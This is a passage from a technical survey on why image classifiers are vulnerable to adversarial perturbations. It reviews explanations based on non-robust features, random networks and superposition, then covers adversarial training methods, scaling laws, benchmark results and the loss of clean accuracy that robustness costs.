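These theorems apply to natural images only if images are spread out in a similar way. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, object that researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets, which one would not expect from concentration alone. One of their CIFAR-10 networks labelled 90.83% of unmodified images correctly and 70.90% under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If every value in the images were independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, this budget would be two standard deviations.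 With the network's error rate of 9.17%, a is −1.33, so at least Φ(0.67), or 75%, of inputs would be within the budget of an error, and robust accuracy could not exceed 25%. The measured 70.90% is an upper estimate, but it is far above 25%.

Images differ from noise because neighbouring pixels tend to rise and fall together. In the extreme case, if all 3,072 values moved in step, the standard deviation along that direction would be about 14. A change of 0.5 would then be only 0.036 standard deviations, so the same inequality would guarantee almost no extra errors. The guarantee is also weak for ℓ∞ budgets, even for noise, because a boundary that depends on a single pixel shifts by only 8/255.

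Mahloujifar and colleagues later used benchmark images to estimate the minimum vulnerability that concentration of measure forces on any classifier, and found that trained networks are far more vulnerable than that. Concentration may limit robustness, but current networks seem to be well short of that limit.

### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues look for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

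$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after an attacker has made the worst allowed change:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in S} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this second test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network will use a faint pattern of pixels as readily as a tail or an ear if the pattern also predicts the label.

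An example with two coordinates shows why this makes a classifier fragile. The first coordinate, x₁, averages ±1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second, x₂, averages ±0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.025. Each coordinate alone separates the classes equally well. The most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance, which gives 4x₁ + 80x₂. Its boundary is about 0.1 from the average member of each class, compared with 1 for a classifier that uses x₁ alone. Using x₂ tilts the boundary and makes the classifier more accurate on clean data, whereas in Tanay and Griffin's account the second coordinate carries no information and the tilt is a mistake.

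To test the idea on real images, Ilyas and colleagues built two kinds of training set. For the first, they recorded the activations of an adversarially trained network's second-to-last layer for each CIFAR-10 training image. They then adjusted the pixels of a different, randomly chosen image until it produced nearly the same activations, and gave it the label of the image it was matched to. Features that the robust network used were therefore still related to the label, while others came from the unrelated starting image. As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinarily trained network. The table gives accuracies on the original test images, with perturbation budgets measured in the ℓ2 norm.

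| Training images and method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Images rebuilt from the robust network, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Images rebuilt from the ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

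Changing only the training images made an ordinarily trained network considerably more robust, although much less robust than an adversarially trained one. Architecture and training method therefore cannot be the whole cause of adversarial examples.

For the second kind of training set, they changed each image by at most 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm so that an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled it as that class. A person would see mislabelled photographs. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unmodified images with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% accuracy, the new network reached 63.3% when the wrong class was random and 43.7% when it was always the next class in the list. The second result is more striking, because a network that relied on the visible content would give the next class's label every time and score close to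 zero. On a nine-class version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% and 64.4%.

The adversarial changes must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the right class in unmodified photographs. This could also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, since separately trained networks would pick up the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted labels and found that the architectures that learned most from these labels were also the most susceptible to adversarial examples made on the original network.

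The journal *Distill* published several replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the attack had also added faint robust features to the images. A linear model restricted to robust features classified 23.5% of test images correctly after training on the random labels, so leakage could explain some of the 63.3%. After training on the shifted labels, it classified only 6.81% correctly, which is worse than guessing, so leakage does not explain the 43.7%.

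Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that lack such predictive patterns in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. His attack fooled one network while keeping the outputs of ten others close to the correct answer. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, it succeeded on 98.6% of images, almost as often as ordinary projected gradient descent. However, only 0.8% of its examples transferred to a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for projected gradient descent. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his examples, the new network classified only 2.5% of the test images correctly.

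Nakkiran also produced adversarial examples without any fragile pattern in the data. Each image was all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. On a pixel scale from −1 to 1, a simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9. But once a network had memorised nearly all 10,000 training images, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 altered its answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data.

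In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that adversarial examples can also come from flaws such as overfitting, and denied that their original paper had claimed otherwise. They argued that fixing those flaws would not eliminate adversarial examples, because useful non-robust features would remain. They added that Nakkiran's examples support their view of transfer, since examples without predictive patterns did not transfer.

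Li, Wang and colleagues later challenged this view in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023). They took images rebuilt to contain only robust or only non-robust features and trained on them with several methods, most of which do not use labels. They then measured how well a simple classifier performed using what each method had learned, as a fraction of the result for the original images. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 with ordinary labelled training, but only 0.141 with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise, and 0.074 with contrastive learning, which learns to recognise altered copies of the same image. Robust features scored 0.880, 0.861 and 0.775 with the same three methods.

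Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method. This narrows the claim of Ilyas and colleagues more than it refutes it, because that claim was about classifiers trained on labels, and a faint pattern that predicts the label is of little use to a method that trains without them. Li and colleagues also found that networks trained on the robust images had limited robustness under AutoAttack, but they used an ℓ∞ budget and the original results were for ℓ2, so the two findings do not directly conflict.

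Adversarial changes are sometimes meaningful to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer would give to an altered image. Their accuracy was well above chance on most of the images.

### Random networks

An untrained network has seen no data, so any fragility it has must come from its architecture and random weights. Consider a network with one hidden layer of k units that computes

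$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \sum_{l=1}^{k} a_l \max(0,\, w_l\cdot x)$$

and assigns the class according to the sign of f(x). Each a_l is +1 or −1 at random, each w_l is a random vector of length about 1, and x has length √d. Each product w_l·x then has a standard deviation of 1. About half the units are active, and their random signs mostly cancel, so f(x) typically has a size of about 0.7. The gradient has a length of about 0.7 too. If the gradient stayed constant, a step of length about 1 would usually bring the output to zero, and a slightly longer one would change the class. For an input of length 55, that is a change of about 2%.

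The difficult part is proving that the gradient hardly changes over a step of this length. In 2021, Bubeck and colleagues proved this for two-layer networks, and Bartlett and colleagues extended the result to deeper ones. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* proves a similar result for random convolutional networks, the type common in image recognition. *Adversarial Robustness Is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang and colleagues, 2022) covers lightly trained networks, whose weights stay close to their random starting values. These networks can classify new data well, but a single gradient step still finds adversarial examples.

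An untrained network has not learned to give correct answers, so these theorems show only that its output changes easily. Full training can also move the weights far from where they started. Starting from random weights, both adversarial training and training on the rebuilt images of Ilyas and colleagues produced much more robust networks. The theorems show that networks usually start out fragile and that training for accuracy alone need not change this. They also imply that the bank with a loan classifier from Snoogle could not treat an adversarial example as a sign of tampering, since an honest supplier's network would probably have them too.

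### Superposition

A more recent explanation involves superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. In this literature, a feature is usually a property, such as "contains a wheel", that the network represents as a direction in the space of its activations. A space with 512 dimensions has room for at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so any further features must overlap with others.

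If h is the activation vector, and feature i has direction v_i (of length 1) and strength a_i, then reading feature j gives

$$v_j\cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i)$$

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because few features are active in any one natural image, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.05 raises the reading of j by 0.5, although feature j has not changed. The linear argument about pixels therefore also applies to internal features.

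Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition is linked to adversarial examples, and Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether each affects the other. They trained toy networks to compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. These networks store more features when fewer are active at once, so the researchers could vary superposition by changing how sparse the inputs were. Greater superposition generally made the networks easier to attack, except for a dip where features were stored in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced the number of features stored per dimension.

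In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only how adversarial training affects superposition, and only indirectly. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned directions. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust ImageNet networks more accurately, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of less superposition. Projected gradient descent also raised the average number of active directions in one late layer from 126 to 351. But autoencoder scores can be misleading, as Shi and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard measures even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

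Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked with classifiers instead. In their synthetic task each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence, so the true label after any change is known exactly. A narrow layer forces the classes to share dimensions. If W_e maps the input to this layer and w_k is the direction that the network reads for class k, the best ℓ2 attack from class j to class k is

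$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

Attacks by projected gradient descent pointed in almost exactly this direction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means identical directions. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a gradient attack on a linear network was almost bound to find that direction. A comparison without compression is more informative. When the layer was wide enough to give every class its own dimension, 1,000 attempts at each tested budget produced no adversarial examples.

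The same study offers an explanation for why attacks transfer between networks. When the input features were independent, networks trained from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement, 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues also inserted narrow layers into image classifiers and checked whether the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Attacks still succeeded at that width, so overlap between the classes in the final layer cannot be the only cause. The researchers describe superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial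 examples, though they acknowledge that their experiments establish only that it is sufficient. The two-coordinate classifier above shows that it is not necessary, since that classifier is fragile without storing anything in overlapping directions.

The relation between superposition and robustness is also less regular in real networks than in toy ones. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) estimated how many features a layer effectively uses from how evenly activity is spread over the directions of a sparse autoencoder. If superposition caused the vulnerability, adversarial training should always lower this number. It did for difficult tasks or small networks, but for simple tasks and large networks it could raise the number while also improving robustness. The total number of features may matter less than which ones overlap. Gorton and Lewis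 had noticed that some robust toy networks were more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest.

### Data and representation together

The two most developed accounts attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features and to superposition. Non-robust features are patterns in the data, while superposition is a way of storing features inside a network, so both can contribute to the same adversarial example. Elimadi (2026) connects them in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, arguing that adversarial training makes a network give up its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and therefore less overlap between them.

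He tested this with Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, using 30 features he called robust, with values up to 6.0, and 70 he called non-robust, with values up to 0.2. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four sparsity levels he tried. Ordinarily trained networks dropped none at the two highest levels.

Elimadi's result is clean partly because of how he set up the test. The attacker's budget was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4. That is several times the largest value a non-robust feature could take, so the attack could outweigh any of them. He also chose sparsity levels at which adversarial training was already known to drop more features. The experiment shows that the proposed causal chain can occur, but not that it occurs in image classifiers.

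To explain the relabelling experiment, Gorton and Lewis suggest that an attack activates overlapping combinations of features the network actually uses, and that a new network trained on the altered images can learn those features. This fits the results of Ilyas and colleagues if different networks arrange their features similarly. Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which don't transfer between networks, could then exploit overlaps specific to one network.

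The accounts differ on what would make a network robust. According to Ilyas and colleagues, a pattern is fragile if an allowed change to the input can reverse it, even if the network stores it separately. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be robust or fragile depending on which others it overlaps with. If they are right, rearranging a network's internal features could improve its robustness without losing information, but if small non-robust patterns are the main cause, the network has to stop using them to become robust. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to reduce superposition throughout a real image classifier while leaving its data and training unchanged. Gorton and Lewis had no method for this, and the narrow layers that Stevinson and colleagues used directly control only the representation just before the output.

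## Adversarial training and the accuracy it costs

Adversarial training is the most direct remedy for adversarial examples, whatever their cause. It involves attacking a network throughout its training and teaching it the right answers for the attacked inputs. The top entries on RobustBench use this method. Networks trained this way usually make more mistakes on unmodified inputs, and much of the research since 2017 has tried to measure or reduce this loss of accuracy.

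### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that minimise the standard risk. Mądry and colleagues proposed minimising the robust risk instead:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\,\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\,\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so projected gradient descent supplies an approximation. With the attack settings that Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used for CIFAR-10, one training step works like this:

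1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 labelled training images.
2. Attack each image by projected gradient descent, with ten steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255.
3. Keep the attacked images fixed and adjust the weights so that the loss on them falls.
4. Discard the attacked images. When the same photograph comes up again, the network has changed, so the attack starts afresh.

The third step treats δ as a constant, although the worst change depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, which implies that if δ is the worst allowed change, the gradient computed with δ held fixed is also the gradient of the maximum loss. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum. Real training satisfies neither condition, but the loss on attacked images still falls steadily.

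Most of the computing time goes into the attack. Bartoldson and colleagues measure computation in forward passes, each of which computes the network's scores for an image. Computing the gradient for the weights takes about two more passes, so an ordinary training step takes three. Each attack step takes two because it needs a gradient for the image only, so ten steps take 20. Their loss function also uses the scores for the unmodified image, which adds one pass during the attack and raises the final update from three passes to six. The total is 27 passes, nine times as many as an ordinary step. With the plain min-max objective, the total is 20 + 3 = 23, nearly eight times as many.

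### TRADES

A classifier can fail under attack because it was already wrong about the unmodified input, or because it was right and an allowed change altered its answer. Zhang and colleagues built their 2019 method, TRADES, on this distinction. If f(x) is the class that the network chooses, then

$$\underbrace{P[\text{wrong under attack}]}_{\text{robust error}} = \underbrace{P[f(x)\neq y]}_{\text{natural error}} + \underbrace{P[f(x)=y \text{ and } f(x+\delta)\neq y \text{ for some } \delta\in S]}_{\text{boundary error}}$$

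The top-ranked CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 unmodified test images, and known attacks change its prediction on another 1,997. Its natural error is therefore 6.3% and its boundary error at least 20.0%. For the ordinarily trained network on the same leaderboard, the figures are 5.2% and 94.8%.

TRADES gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L(\theta,x,y) + \beta \max_{\delta\in S} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

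Here p_θ(x) is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the classes, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on unmodified images. The second penalises any change in the output caused by a perturbation within the budget, whether or not the original output was right, so it doesn't use the label. The weight β balances the two terms, with β = 0 giving ordinary training and a very large β favouring a network that gives the same output for every image.

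In *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a small network, ResNet-18, had 79.67% clean and 47.62% robust accuracy when trained with TRADES, compared with 82.92% and 46.74% when trained with the plain min-max objective. TRADES lowered clean accuracy by more than three points and raised robust accuracy by less than one.

A higher β does not always make the network more robust. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied β for a vision transformer, an architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy rose slightly to a peak at β = 3, but fell overall from 71.22% to 70.69%. Earlier work had found that 5 was best for WideResNets, the convolutional networks most common in this field. Reusing a value of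 β from another architecture can therefore lower clean accuracy without improving robustness.

### Robust overfitting and synthetic images

During adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images often peaks and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Ordinary training on the same data overfits much less.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, trace the problem to hard examples, the training images that a network misclassifies most often as it learns. They trained on CIFAR-10 and reduced the size of the weight updates after 100 passes through the data, a routine step that lets a network fit finer details. Robust accuracy then began to rise on the 10,000 hardest training images and fell rapidly on the test images, while accuracy on the 10,000 easiest images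 stayed the same.

The network seems to memorise the hard images. Robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest could reach 100% when they were in the training set, but it was 0% when Lee and colleagues left them out. They also trained networks on only the 10,000 hardest images. Ordinary training worked almost as well on these as on the 10,000 easiest, with 77.60% clean accuracy compared with 78.46%. Adversarial training failed on the hardest images, reaching 19.92% clean and 8.68% robust accuracy, compared with 61.63% and 39.56% on the easiest.

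An attack makes hard images disproportionately harder. Suppose a two-class network gives an easy image a score of 6 in favour of the right class and a hard image a score of 1. With the usual loss, an image's influence on the weights is proportional to one minus the probability of the right class, which is 0.0025 for the easy image and 0.27 for the hard one. If an attack lowers both scores by 1, these figures become 0.007 and 0.50. The easy image still has almost no influence, while the hard one has nearly twice as much as before. The network can then reduce the loss by memorising the hard image, without learning anything that applies to other images.

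A network can memorise 50,000 photographs, but it can hardly memorise hundreds of millions of images that it sees only once or twice. Researchers therefore train a diffusion model on the CIFAR-10 training images and use it to generate new ones. This adds no new photographs, only plausible variations on the old ones, yet it helps a great deal. Wu and colleagues mixed original and generated images in different proportions and measured robust accuracy with 40 steps of projected gradient descent:

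| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Clean and robust accuracy both rose by about 17 points between the first row and the fourth. In the first row, much of the accuracy loss that seems to come from training for robustness actually came from a shortage of data. The effect is probably unusually large, because vision transformers need more data than convolutional networks and Wu and colleagues did not use early stopping, a standard protection against overfitting.

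### Robust accuracy since 2017

The table shows progress on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack. The 2020 and 2021 figures, for networks by Gowal and colleagues, come from leaderboard data in Talluri's paper. The 2023 figures, for a network by Peng and colleagues, come from Wu and colleagues.

| Year | Developers | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
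| 2017 | Mądry and colleagues | Min-max training | 87.3% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | Gowal and colleagues | Larger network, extra photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | Gowal and colleagues | Generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | Peng and colleagues | Better generator, adjusted architecture | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | More compute, better divided | 93.68% | 73.71% |
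| 2025 | Wu and colleagues | Vision transformer, longer training | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points in the first three years and by nine points in the next five. Better training practice accounts for a small part of the early gain. Wang, Ye and colleagues reran the plain min-max method on a medium-sized WideResNet and reached 50.96% robust accuracy. They used no extra images but kept the best version of the model from each run.

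The 2024 network was still first on the leaderboard in the spring of 2026. AutoAttack had overestimated the robustness of the runner-up, MeanSparse, and RobustBench lists a similar correction for a MeanSparse network on CIFAR-100, from 44.78% to 42.25%. The vision transformer's 74.97% would be the highest figure on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, but the model is not among the top three entries, so the figure depends on its developers' own run of AutoAttack.

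### Scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is stuck for lack of scale. They trained eight WideResNets, with between 6 and 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million generated images each. By changing the generator they produced training sets of seven different qualities, measured by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images that is zero for a perfect match. They then fitted formulas to the results, of which the simplest is

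$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{p}} + \frac{B}{D^{q}} + E$$

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow. E is the loss that remains however large both become. Better images reduce E and also change B. The formula predicted the losses of networks trained on two sets of images not used to fit it.

Bartoldson and colleagues found that, with good images, the network and the training set should grow at about the same rate. By this rule, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. A network with 79 million weights, trained with the same computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about a percentage point more than the larger network. They then trained a much larger network on 500 million images, counting repeats, and reached 73.71%, the highest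 robust accuracy on the leaderboard.

The formulas also predict that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computation and perfect images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that humans perform at about the same level, and that reaching it with present methods would take roughly 10^30 arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of 2024's leading graphics processors. Their best network took a little over 10^21 operations.

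That is an extrapolation by a factor of nearly a billion. At 10^25 operations, the three versions of the scaling law already predicted losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63 for the same set of images. The laws also describe only WideResNets trained with TRADES and a ten-step attack. The estimate is good evidence that enlarging these networks is a hopeless way to reach 90%, but weak evidence about what other architectures or training methods could do.

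### Attacked images that people misread

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer matched their labels. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions, and the three team members then labelled the originals.

On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 attacked images perfectly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. GPT-4 labelled 44.12% of the 2,629 correctly, which gives 85.31% on the same assumption.

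The researchers called an attacked image valid if at least two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer. The rest did not clearly show anything. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

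The study shows that invalid images exist, since anyone can see that the horse has gone from a picture labelled "horse", but it is too small to establish what share of the images are invalid. The labellers were three colleagues who knew the purpose of the experiment. Their accuracy was just under 90% on the original versions, about 25 points higher than on the attacked ones, so they misread roughly one in ten of these tiny pictures without any attack. That accounts for perhaps three of the ten points missing from the human score, so the match between 90.46% and the predicted ceiling may be partly a coincidence. The figure also does not measure human robustness, because the attack was aimed at the network and nobody searched for changes that would mislead people.

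Larger experiments support the finding that adversarial changes to images can mislead people. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues found that changes designed to fool ordinary networks also misled people, but only when people saw the images briefly. Veerabadran and colleagues reported in 2023 that even subtle changes of this kind can bias people's choices. Gaziv and colleagues, also in 2023, tested small ℓ2 changes to full-size ImageNet photographs. According to Bartoldson and colleagues' summary of that study, people were easier to mislead when the attacked network had first been made robust, and more time did not always help them.

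This suggests that the problem grows as networks improve. An attack can fool an ordinary network with faint patterns that people ignore, but to fool a robust one it has to change something that people also use. The budget of 8/255 may have been small enough to preserve the label in attacks on the networks of 2017, but too large for some images in attacks on today's networks. Preliminary tests by Bartoldson and colleagues indicate that attacks during training can produce invalid images too. Adversarial training would then teach the network some wrong labels, which could be one reason it loses clean accuracy.

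### How much clean accuracy is lost

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy of an ordinary network for comparison. Bunzel compared the 186 robust models from RobustBench with several such baselines. The table shows how many percentage points lower the robust models' average clean accuracy is than each baseline's.

| Dataset and budget | Average clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to same architecture only |
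|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.49% | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.79% | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.61% | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.12% | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) |

The choice of baseline can nearly double the apparent loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, the best ordinary model has 91.0% accuracy and the median one on the list has 82.6%, so the gap is 17.88 points measured from the best model and 9.48 from the median. The best model is a poor baseline because it may also have a better architecture and far more training data. Bunzel tried to exclude models that use extra data, but the best ImageNet result stayed at 91.0%. That result belongs to CoCa, which was trained on billions of outside images, so the filter missed at least one such model.

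Comparing models of the same architecture is fairer, but often no one has published the accuracy of the version trained without adversarial examples. In 94 of his 184 matches, Bunzel used a related architecture as a proxy. For the large WideResNet-70-16, for example, he used the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which has 95.34% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A larger ordinary network would probably do better, so this proxy may understate the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

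On CIFAR-100 the proxies seem to have the opposite effect, apparently because of an error. Bunzel puts the most robust model there, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its proxy. The proxy's accuracy would then be 95.34%, which is exactly the smaller network's accuracy on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, he gives only 80.75% for WideResNet-28-10, a common architecture of the same family. The direct matches are therefore the better guide. They show average accuracy losses of 4.0 to 14.0 points, though they cover only ten models for CIFAR-100 and nine for the ℓ2 budget.

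The averages also include old and unusual networks. The small network trained so that its robustness can be proved has the largest gap, at 54.77 points below the best ordinary model. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 77.35% for those published in 2024.

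Training the same network with both standard and adversarial training avoids the problem of finding a baseline. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, did this with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. Adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy from 96.26% to 85.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 86.10% to 64.14% on CIFAR-100, and raised its robust accuracy from zero to 41.16% and 22.58%, respectively. These losses are larger than Bunzel's averages, probably in part because the researchers used no generated images. On CIFAR-10 test images degraded by heavy noise, blur and similar faults, the loss was 7.4 points instead of 11.2.

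### Attempts to reduce the cost

One approach keeps an ordinary classifier and a robust one and mixes their outputs. Let the mixture give weight α to the robust classifier's probabilities and 1 − α to the ordinary one's, with α above one half. Suppose that, under every allowed change, the robust classifier puts the right class ahead of all others by a margin of at least m. The ordinary classifier can be completely wrong, but it can shift the comparison by at most 1 − α, so the mixture stays correct whenever

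$$\alpha m > 1-\alpha, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad m > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

With α = 0.6, the required margin is 0.67. Suppose the robust classifier narrowly misclassifies an unmodified picture of a cat, giving dog 0.40 and cat 0.35. If the ordinary classifier gives cat 0.98 and dog 0.01, the mixture gives cat 0.60 and dog 0.24, which corrects the mistake. If an attacker alters the picture and the robust classifier still gives cat 0.90 and dog 0.05, the mixture remains correct even if the ordinary classifier gives dog a probability of 1. The method loses robust accuracy on images that the robust classifier gets right by a margin smaller than 0.67.

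MixedNUTS, which Bai and colleagues published in 2024, combines two trained classifiers non-linearly, without further training. Its clean accuracy is 95.23%, about 1.5 points above the top-ranked entry on RobustBench. That is 4.27 points below the best ordinary model, the smallest gap among the CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in Bunzel's comparison. But MixedNUTS ranks below the top three on RobustBench, so its robust accuracy is no higher than the third entry's 71.59%.

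Other methods change how training treats difficult images. Lee and colleagues first removed the 10,000 hardest images from the training set, which made the network more robust but less accurate on clean images. They then kept these images but softened their labels, with the hardest images getting the softest labels, so that the network was no longer trained to be nearly certain about them. This preserved most of the clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy further.

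Wang, Ye and colleagues studied images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the budget. Weakening the training attack on these images improved clean accuracy and hardly affected the network's final robustness. Weakening the attack on all other images made the network much less robust. Their full method also includes a term that encourages the network's output to vary smoothly between attacked versions of an image.

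Wang, Ding and Wang updated only the weights with the largest gradients under attack, 3.6% of the total in the vision transformer. When they set the 5% of the fully trained network's weights with the largest such gradients to zero, its accuracy under a 20-step attack fell from 43.60% to 3.70%. Zeroing a random 5% lowered it only to 39.48%. Updating so few weights saves memory and preserves robustness but, as the researchers acknowledge, doesn't reduce the loss of clean accuracy.

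| Change to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, before and after | Robust accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the 10,000 hardest images | 87.19% → 84.70% | 51.80% → 53.36% |
| Softening labels by difficulty | 87.19% → 87.13% | 51.80% → 54.03% |
| Weaker attacks near the boundary, with the smoothness term | 87.49% → 87.54% | 50.96% → 51.76% |
| Updating 3.6% of the weights | 85.04% → 82.55% | 41.16% → 41.61% |

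The attacks and networks differ between studies, so only the changes within each row are meaningful. The best of these methods don't measurably reduce accuracy, but they add only one or two points of robustness, far less than the 17 points that Wu and colleagues gained from generated images. Still, the results in the second and third rows suggest that standard adversarial training wastes effort on images that are too close to another class to withstand the largest allowed perturbation.

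Some larger gains of 2026 come from changes to the network itself, and they are harder to trust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes a module that adjusts activations. Under gradient-based attacks, it raised the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 by 4.99 points, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. MeanSparse and k-Winners-Take-All also altered activations, and their scores fell when researchers adapted the attacks to them.

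Kai Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, replaced the last layer of Bartoldson and colleagues' network with one that compares an image's features with typical features of each class. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. The new layer's output changes abruptly, which masks gradients, so Wang attacked smoother substitutes for the layer and added an attack that uses only queries. This is a serious attempt at an adaptive test, but Wang also developed the defence. The unmodified network's 74.1% in this test is also higher than its 73.71% on the leaderboard, so 76.4% is not a new record.

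### When clean accuracy rises

Adversarial training can improve clean accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues found in 2014 that it lowered a network's error rate on unmodified handwritten digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The attacked digits acted as extra training data, and digits are distinct enough to remain readable after large changes.

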